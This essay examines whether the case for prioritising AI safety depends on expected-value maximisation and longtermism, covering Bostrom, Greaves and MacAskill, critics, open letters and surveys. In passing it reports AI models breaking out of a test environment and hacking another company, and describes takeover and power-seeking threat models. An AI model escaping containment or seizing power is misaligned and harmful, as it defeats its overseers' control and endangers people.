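# Expected-value and longtermist premises in the case for AI safety

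## Expected value, longtermism and the argument for giving AI risk priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and policy work aimed at making AI systems do what people intend and preventing them from causing disasters. Some people think it deserves money and talent ahead of almost anything else, including causes like malaria prevention, whose benefits come soon and are easy to count.

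One well-known argument for that ranking comes from moral philosophy. It holds that humanity's future could be very long and include a great many people, and that an AI catastrophe could destroy all of it. Even a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe would therefore be worth more on average than the certain good the same money would do elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general form of the argument at Oxford in 2003. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, also at Oxford, later stated it more rigorously and applied it to AI. The argument has spread with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and that has supplied much of AI safety's funding and many of its people. Critics have objected to nearly every step, and some also complain that people in these circles accept the whole framework without examining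 it.

### Difference made times value at stake

Stripped down, the argument is a multiplication:

priority = difference made × value at stake

One calculates the expected value of spending a given sum of money or year of work on each option, then picks the option with the highest.

The method depends on *expected value*, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a 10% chance of saving fifty people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. *Expected-value maximization* is the further rule that one should always choose the option with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities involved. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give an example where the rule is hard to accept, a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion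 chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, so a maximizer takes it, and almost certainly the thousand people die and no one is saved. Many people who use expected values in ordinary planning would reject that gamble.

The *difference made* is the change in the probability of catastrophe that a particular person, grant or policy brings about. *Baseline risk* is the probability of catastrophe if one does nothing. If a grant reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%, the baseline risk is 10% and the difference made is a thousandth of a percentage point. The two are easy to confuse because people usually quote their *p(doom)*, an informal name for one's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. That number is much closer to a baseline risk. Someone with a very high p(doom) may still have no reason to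 work on AI if they think nothing they could do would change it.

*Extinction risk* is the risk that all humans die, while *existential risk* also includes any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be both an extinction and an existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that an AI police force kept in power forever would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive.

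How bad such an event is depends on who counts. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people count too, including those whose existence depends on our choices. On a *person-affecting view*, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so creating extra people is not in itself a benefit. If everyone died painlessly tonight, the loss to some eight billion people would matter on both views, but the loss of all the descendants they would have had would matter only on the impersonal view.

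Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define *longtermism* as roughly the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. A longtermist might press a government to consider how its buried nuclear waste will affect people ten thousand years from now. *Strong longtermism* is the view that what matters most about the choices we make now is how they affect the far future. A strong longtermist choosing between two charities would first compare their effects about a century from now and later, and only then consider whom they help this year.

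### Bostrom's sums

The argument began outside AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. On those assumptions, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ lives. If only biological people are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds 10¹³ lives a second.

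Bostrom took numbers like these as a reason to put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while failure would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years (one per cent of a billion years is ten million). He concluded that a utilitarian can simplify the command to maximize expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, people now tend to use the phrase, which comes from his title, to mean the loss from failed expansion rather than the loss from delay.

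Bostrom did not think the conclusion holds on every moral view. For a person-affecting utilitarian, sudden extinction would cut about forty years from each of the six billion or so lives then in progress. That would be a disaster in the same range as world poverty and disease, and reducing the risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". The stakes are higher if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of that below, say, 1%. But speed would then matter as well as safety, because people would die of old age during any delay.

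Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put the case with larger numbers. He took 10⁵² lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers, as a lower bound on what a technologically mature civilisation could produce. He gave that bound only a 1% chance of being correct, and then considered cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". Such a cut, he wrote, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Redoing the sum gives something else:

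- expected lives: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- cut in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- expected gain: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives
- printed result: 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives

The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. A reader on an effective altruism forum ran into the same problem in a post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. A commenter on that post tried the old British billion, a million million, but the figures still don't match. The gain is then 10²⁴ lives and the printed result is 10²⁶, which is a hundred times too high.

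The error does not weaken the conclusion, since on the modern meaning of "billion" the correct answer favours Bostrom's case even more. But it is odd that a calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing what a reader would conclude from it. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the starting number, and the careful-looking discounts for uncertainty barely affect it.

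A smaller calculation in the same paper is correct. If a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, and each life lasts a hundred years, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism, accepts that multiplication. But in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objects to calling the reduction tiny, because the reduction applies to the risk accumulated over the whole billion years and not just to this century's.

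He also separates two meanings of "reducing risk by 1%". An *absolute* cut lowers the risk by one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9%. A *relative* cut lowers it by a hundredth of its value, from 10% to 9.9%. Bostrom's calculations depend on absolute cuts. Estimates of what spending can achieve often start from relative cuts, and multiplying a relative cut by the baseline risk gives the absolute cut.

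### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill include AI in the calculation and replace Bostrom's argument about stars with a comparison between charities. Their benchmark is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They ask whether any spending aimed at the far future does better.

The argument depends first on how many future people to expect. Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario has ten billion lives per century on Earth for ten thousand centuries, or 10¹⁴ in total. Their largest, with digital minds across the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵. Because the scenarios differ by so many powers of ten, the largest one to which a person gives any credence dominates the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They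 worry about a case built entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also calculate with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement or digital minds.

Longtermists must also show that what we do now still matters in the far future, since most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. They look for states of the world that last once entered. Extinction is one. Rule by a superintelligent AI, a system that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task, would be another, because such a system could copy itself indefinitely and would not age. It might take power for itself, or an authoritarian leader might use it to lock in an ideology for good. An action that changes the odds of entering one lasting state rather than another keeps its effect for as long as that state lasts.

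According to Greaves and MacAskill, experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%. They use 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion, carefully spent, would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Each $100 is a ten-millionth of the $1 billion, so it lowers the probability by one in a trillion. Multiplying this by the number of future lives gives the expected benefit. They make similar calculations for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics.

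| Expected lives saved or added per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate of the number of future people, AI is the only one of the three risks where spending still does more good than spending on bednets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI estimate also has the weakest evidence behind it. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the chance that a very large one strikes in the next hundred years (1 in 150 million) and of the cost of finding those not yet tracked (at most $1.2 billion). For AI, they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and they cite nothing for the claim that a billion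 dollars would avert one catastrophe in a hundred.

They do show what would overturn the result. With 10¹⁴ future people, a baseline risk of 0.001% and a relative reduction in that risk of 0.001% per billion dollars, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. They call that combination of beliefs unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious.

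Their figures also date from 2021, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect "crucial" to their argument and expect diminishing returns as funding grows. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) lists government institutes in Britain and the United States among the bodies now working on the problem. The next billion dollars would probably achieve less than the first would have, unless researchers now know much better how to spend it.

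The conclusion is narrower than the phrase "strong longtermism" suggests. Greaves and MacAskill defend it for a society or a donor who can spend on any cause, and for a graduate choosing a career (in their example, as a development economist or an AI safety researcher). In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that such standard arguments establish a minimal form of the view. They leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

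### Four premises

The expected-value argument for giving AI risk priority depends on four claims, about which decision rule to use, how valuable the future is, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much difference one's own effort makes. A person can reject any one of them and still accept the others.

Some objections accept the estimates but question whether we should maximise expected value. The main worry is *fanaticism*, the view that for any certain good, some sufficiently enormous good is better even if its probability is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill rank it among the weakest points in their own case. Thorstad's list of possible objections also includes risk aversion, but Greaves and MacAskill think it supports their case, since a cautious person has more reason to guard against catastrophe. They also think the argument doesn't require a utilitarian view of duty. When the stakes are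 very high, and the choice involves no serious wrong and only minor personal sacrifice, they hold that most moral theories will say one ought to take an option close to the best. Giving to one charity instead of another seems to meet those conditions, at least for people in rich countries.

The value of the future depends on population ethics and on whether lives count for less because they come later. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest yearly discount on future welfare would defeat their argument, though Bostrom thought his own could survive some discounting. In Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-bound scenario, a hundred million lives a year for ever, discounted at 1% a year, add up to about ten billion lives. If $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion, it then saves 0.01 lives in expectation, less than half what bednets achieve.

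Person-affecting views threaten the case for preventing extinction in a similar way. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is different, because there may be a vast population with or without a takeover, and the question is how well those beings live. I would not lean too heavily on this reply if those beings are machines. If an AI killed everyone and left behind systems that feel nothing, the catastrophe would be extinction, and the reply would no longer apply.

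One can dispute the probability of catastrophe without taking any view on future generations, because it is a question for computer science and the philosophy of agency. Thorstad's 2026 paper does this. One common argument for high risk is that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful and would therefore seek it. Thorstad answers that showing power is useful for a goal falls far short of showing it is worth pursuing to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. If he is right, the baseline risk is lower, but the decision rule is unaffected.

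The remaining factor is how much difference safety work makes, and the evidence for it is the thinnest. A person may think the risk is real but doubt that anyone knows how to lower it, or suspect that some safety work makes matters worse. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They add that if no present project is good enough, society could pay for research to find a better one, or invest the money until one turns up.

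How much a doubt about the case for AI safety matters depends on how many future people we expect. At 10²⁴ lives, AI safety spending does about forty trillion times as much expected good per dollar as bednets. Showing that the risk is a thousand times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill suppose would not change that ranking. Only an objection to the decision rule, the value of the future, or the assumption that the spending helps rather than harms could. At 10¹⁴ lives, the ratio is 4,000, and ordinary empirical doubts start to matter.

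If their figures are applied only to the roughly eight billion people now alive, and a catastrophe would kill all of them, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of the bednet figure. If the baseline risk is 1%, the bottom of the expert range they cite, rather than 0.1%, $100 saves 0.08 lives, about three times the bednet figure. Both results depend on the guess about what a billion dollars would achieve, so neither proves much about actual spending. But they suggest that whether the case for AI safety needs to count future people may depend on a fairly ordinary disagreement about risk.

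### The charge that nobody examines the frame

Critics were complaining about how supporters hold these premises before the current wave of interest in AI. In 2020 the blogger vmasrani opened *against longtermism* with a line from a draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which in effect told readers to lean towards strong longtermism until some objection proves damning. That puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Thorstad wrote in 2023 that many of the most important parameters in debates about existential risk are "neither modeled nor discussed". *longtermism an impracticable attempt to reason our way into*, a more sympathetic forum essay replying to the 2025 volume, concedes something close to the charge. Its author does not see many people waiting for decision theorists to solve the problem of fanaticism before they let longtermist principles guide them.

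However, philosophers examine these premises extensively. Thorstad published his criticism through the same Oxford institute that published *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and he is one of the three editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page collection by supporters and critics. But engineers and policy staff do most AI safety work, and some of them may never have read this literature and may not rely on it.

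The charge is testable once it is split into three questions.

- Is the frame shared? If many people in AI safety reject longtermism or expected-value maximization, it is wrong to describe the field as resting on them. Published arguments and surveys of researchers bear on this.
- Is it needed? The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a popular version of the case, 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, which asks readers to put survival first because extinction would end every other chance to solve our problems. One can accept that without multiplying anything by 10²⁴. The test is whether the priority on AI survives when one drops each premise in turn.
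- Do criticisms get an answer? Here the evidence is the record: whether supporters reply to the strongest objections, whether they ever change a number or a conclusion as a result, and how they treat the people who raise them.

Most researchers could easily hold a premise that none of them needs to justify giving AI priority. That would be harmless, even if nobody had examined the premise in years. The charge would be serious if the priority on AI depended on a premise that critics had weakened and supporters had not defended.

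## What published arguments for AI safety rest on

Arguments for more work on AI safety appear in blog posts, books, open letters and academic papers. One way to test whether an argument depends on longtermism is to assume that only people alive today matter and check whether its conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't need longtermism, even if its author is a longtermist.

Most published arguments for AI safety support only the claim that AI risk deserves serious attention and more money than it gets. That claim is fairly easy to defend, but it is much harder to argue that AI safety deserves the next dollar ahead of bednets.

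### Pitches without the far future

By 2022, effective altruists often introduced newcomers to AI risk by first explaining why people thousands of years from now matter. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) thought this was strange, because people can care about the risk without a theory about the distant future. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If she was right, anyone under about fifty had reason to fear that AI with goals its makers never intended would kill "you and everyone you know".

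Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone alive is worth about 7,000 lives, and that saving 7,000 lives through the best global health charities costs about $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent well on existential risk would probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's figures, applied only to people now alive, support this if the baseline risk is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

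In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (“x-risk” is short for existential risk), Neel Nanda (2022) argued that it is enough for a newcomer to accept that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in Nanda's lifetime, and that pandemics, natural or engineered, have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and did not really identify as a longtermist. He wrote that none of these views had important implications for his actions.

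Nanda asks readers to agree that it is worth spending a lot to avert a terrible outcome that may never come. He does not ask them to maximise expected value either, and he points out that people who reject that rule still want the risk of a bridge or plane failing to be far below 0.1%.

Both of Nanda's claims are about baseline risk, not how much difference one person's career would make. He accepts that a person could agree with him about the risk and still reasonably put climate change, global poverty or factory farming first. He also says the moral arguments for strong longtermism may matter much more for readers who think the risks fall below his thresholds.

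The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes the risks of AI seriously, but in his essay *Why I Am Not a Longtermist* he objected to reasoning that multiplies tiny, uncertain probabilities by the value of a vast future. He has written about AI risks with Ben Edelman, and he later joined OpenAI to work on safety.

In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that the contentious claim about AI is an empirical one. He compares it to a case in which someone studying a bednet programme discovers a new malaria parasite that will very likely wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now living. That person would need to convince others that the parasite was real, and trying to convert them to the philosophy that had led to the discovery would be a waste of time.

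Eli Lifland disagreed after stress-testing arguments of this kind, concluding that existential risk is the priority only if one counts future people. Yglesias replied that ranking causes is a little artificial. He said he already does nearly everything he can about AI by writing the occasional column, and that giving a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health doesn't reduce that work. This reasoning works for a columnist, who can write about one cause and donate to another, but a foundation with $100 million to give away has to rank causes.

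Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely least on the value of future generations. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill every person on Earth, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. If the probability is that high, saving the eight billion people alive today is reason enough. Their case rests entirely on their account of how such a system would behave, and readers who think that account is wrong will find little else in the argument to persuade them.

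### How little one has to believe

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, went looking for the weakest premises that would still do the job. His argument runs as follows:

- Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
- Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is slow, people could gradually lose control of their own affairs.
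- We should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that we cannot be confident of surviving is a credible risk.
- Therefore AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell's argument does not appeal to future generations. It does not rely on expected-value maximization either, since its third step only sets a threshold above which a risk deserves attention. The 1% is the probability that the technology arrives, and the probability of a catastrophe is lower. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving, and disaster a 10% chance if it does, is giving disaster a 0.1% chance overall. Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take, and he is addressing people who think the subject is not worth discussing.

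An AI researcher who posts as fergusq rejected most of Chappell's argument in the comments. fergusq argued that any single decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that today's language models do not raise that chance because they cannot work out which abilities they lack and efficiently learn them. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in a randomly chosen one. fergusq replied that Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer had also excited people in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose digital computer came a hundred years later.

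David Mathers, another commenter, made a rough calculation. He started from a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade, and divided that by five to be cautious about the coming decade. He thought the resulting 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

Whether the right figure is 0.5% or 1% makes little difference to the argument, but Vasco Grilo's much lower estimate does matter. He put the risk of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years at one in ten million. At that risk, the expected loss among people now alive is about 800 deaths, too few for any argument confined to the present generation to make the risk a global priority. Anyone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future people would still count 10¹⁷ expected lives at stake, though Grilo does not think that long-term effects make the matter urgent.

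fergusq raised a further objection, which applies even if one grants the 1%. AI safety is no longer neglected, because companies, universities and governments all work on it. And it is not tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. Mathers, who had defended Chappell on the probability, was only partly in disagreement. He thinks society should spend something on AI risk, is unsure whether effective altruists should, and gives his own money to animal welfare.

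### Open letters and official reports

People who sign short statements rarely explain why. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't mention future generations or people now alive, so a strong longtermist and a parent worried only about their own children could sign with equal conviction.

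The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and some thirty governments support, covers a much wider range of risks. The 2026 edition groups them into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society, and loss of human control is one risk among many. The report's general argument for acting is precautionary. The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early and be unprepared if they wait. This argument does not depend on how many people will live in the distant future. In a comment on Chappell's post, fergusq complained that phrases like "impending risk" add an urgency that the evidence does not support.

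In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development if that became necessary. They hope to help "industry, government, and society at large", and do not mention extinction or future generations.

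The signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction in a crisis.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave fuller reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The benefits he describes are ones that people alive today could enjoy. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Amodei has survived cancer, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The dangers he describes are also near-term: loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm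 of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also answers the objection that there is nothing yet to study. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

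In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This claim about the difference their actions make is convenient for him to believe, since the case for founding Anthropic depends on careful developers being able to make AI safer.

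Leaving the long future out of the calculation can even count against a slowdown, because people now alive would die during any delay. Bostrom, who raised the point in 2003, modelled the trade-off in a 2026 paper. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of its benefits.

### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley deliberately test whether the case for preventing catastrophes holds without longtermist premises. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, they ask what the US government should spend if it counts only benefits to its own citizens and uses the methods it already applies to road safety and pollution.

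Those methods depend on the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate it from how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or how much they spend on safety products such as smoke alarms. If people will typically pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and nobody has to put a price on a particular person.

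Even a small reduction in risk can have a large expected value. Suppose a policy takes 0.1 percentage points off the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans. In expectation, it saves about 330,000 lives, worth about $3.3 trillion at $10 million per life.

Shulman and Thornley use more cautious assumptions and get a smaller figure:

- They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
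- A 0.1-point cut in the risk this decade therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays all the costs now, gets the whole benefit in ten years, and discounts it at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would achieve this cut. It includes vaccine development, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting people not yet born, since about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. On assumptions they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point cut, the benefits are more than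 twenty times the costs.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the paper puts the total risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of that risk, and a cut of 0.5 points more than a quarter. To support the smaller figure, the paper suggests that across a large set of imagined worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

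AI safety work would have to deliver only a small part of the 0.1-point reduction to justify its cost, however. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they itemise. If a 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion, that $10 billion pays for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

The package passes this test but still saves far fewer lives per dollar than bednets. Counting everyone in the world and not just Americans, a 0.1-point cut in risk saves 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. Even a 0.5-point cut costs $16,000 per life, against roughly $4,000 for bednets. The $10 billion for AI would match bednets on its own if it cut the risk by 0.05 points, which is half the cut expected from the whole package in the cautious calculation. A government that will spend millions of dollars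 to save one citizen on the roads should clearly fund this work, but a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible might reasonably choose bednets.

### Where the long future still changes the answer

Shulman and Thornley find that longtermism would require even governments to do more in three ways. Governments would fund refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, which would save few of the people now alive but might save everyone who comes after. They would also pay for measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. And they would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%.

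Some argue that spending more than an ordinary cost-benefit test justifies would achieve little, because the best measures already pass that test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation permanently, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

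A government could still fund some refuges, because cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens will pay for moral causes. An average of $5 a year from each American would total $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not push governments for more, even in private. A policy that put future generations first could mean cutting pensions and medical care, and most voters would reject it.

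Alexander also had trouble finding realistic cases where longtermists and people who count only the living would choose differently. His example was a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living would be indifferent, while a longtermist would take the 1% chance. He said that nobody ever gets the chance to lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

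Commenters on his post suggested more plausible cases. One thought that a longtermist would rank AI among the most important problems even if the risk over the next thirty years were only 0.1%, whereas someone discounting the future at 5% a year might not. Another pointed out that, for someone who counts only the living, raising a pandemic's death toll from 80% to 81% of people is as bad as raising it from 99% to 100%, while a longtermist cares far more about the last 1%.

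MacAskill also replied to Alexander. He agreed that strong longtermism usually recommends the same actions as its weaker form at present, and that catastrophic risks would matter enormously even if people cared only about the next twenty years. But he doubted that longtermists and others fully agree on what to do, and thought any agreement was fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who cared about AI safety only because they feared for their own lives might lose interest. Others might decide that aligned AI would be so good for them that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up AI development. He also worried about a future in which humans survive but AI locks in bad values, which a pitch about everyone dying leaves out.

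### How the largest funder divides its money

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and it has never relied on a single view about future people. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called its method *worldview diversification*. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that the far future matters most. The foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, whereas a strict maximizer would fund only the one with the highest expected value. Karnofsky's reasons included diminishing returns within each area and the value of keeping expertise in several fields in case the foundation changed its mind.

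Coefficient Giving funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. Its AI grants grew as part of a program it called "longtermism" and later renamed "global catastrophic risks". The new name fits a case for AI safety that doesn't depend on the interests of future people, but the change is weak evidence that the foundation's reasons changed.

### Public arguments and private reasons

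The same difficulty applies to nearly everything above, because people choose their public arguments to persuade. Alexander thought philosophers whose real motive is the long term should say so, but he openly preferred to talk to everyone else about existential risk, because that argument requires fewer controversial assumptions. In his reply, MacAskill cited tests of which messages the educated public liked best.

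Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the July 2026 letter for not spelling out the full existential threat, since this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. He would have been more explicit himself. We therefore can't infer much about how many signatories fear extinction from the letter not mentioning it.

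In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) presented AI as a test of whether humanity survives its own power. There he also warned against language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, which he blames for a backlash against AI safety. His September essay appeared while Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation in a share sale, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing, though he chose to take it at face value.

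The documents are good evidence about whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism, since anyone can check whether a conclusion follows without it, but poor evidence about how many people in the field are longtermists. Nanda's post is better evidence of that than the letters, because he was writing for effective altruists and had little to gain by telling them he doubted their moral philosophy. He is only one person, though, and anonymous surveys can reach many more.

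## What surveys show about the premises researchers hold

Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of AI safety researchers whether they are longtermists or whether they maximise expected value. Surveys of effective altruists have included those questions, but only some of the respondents work on AI. Surveys of people who work on AI have covered other topics, mostly how likely a catastrophe is.

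*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, describes the safety field's trajectory as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism, which treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. That may be true of the field's funders and founders but not of its current researchers.

### How many effective altruists are longtermists

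Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys effective altruists. In November and December 2022, about 3,000 people rated how much priority different causes deserve, and for the first time they also said how far they agreed with several philosophical statements. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, in *EA Survey*, reported these answers:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
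| Comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| Roughly risk-neutral, even at the cost of probably achieving nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |

The statement about the very long-term future is close to strong longtermism, so 46% is high support for such a demanding claim. A respondent could think the distant future very important and still not call it "the most important consideration". The answers also clustered towards both ends of the scale, which suggests that one group accepts the view and another rejects it.

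Someone who is risk-neutral thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives is exactly as good as saving one life for certain. Expected-value maximization requires risk neutrality, which slightly more respondents rejected than accepted. Two thirds were comfortable with work that has a low probability of success, but the survey statement didn't specify how low. A person who would back a campaign with a 5% chance of success could agree with the statement and still refuse Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-trillion gamble.

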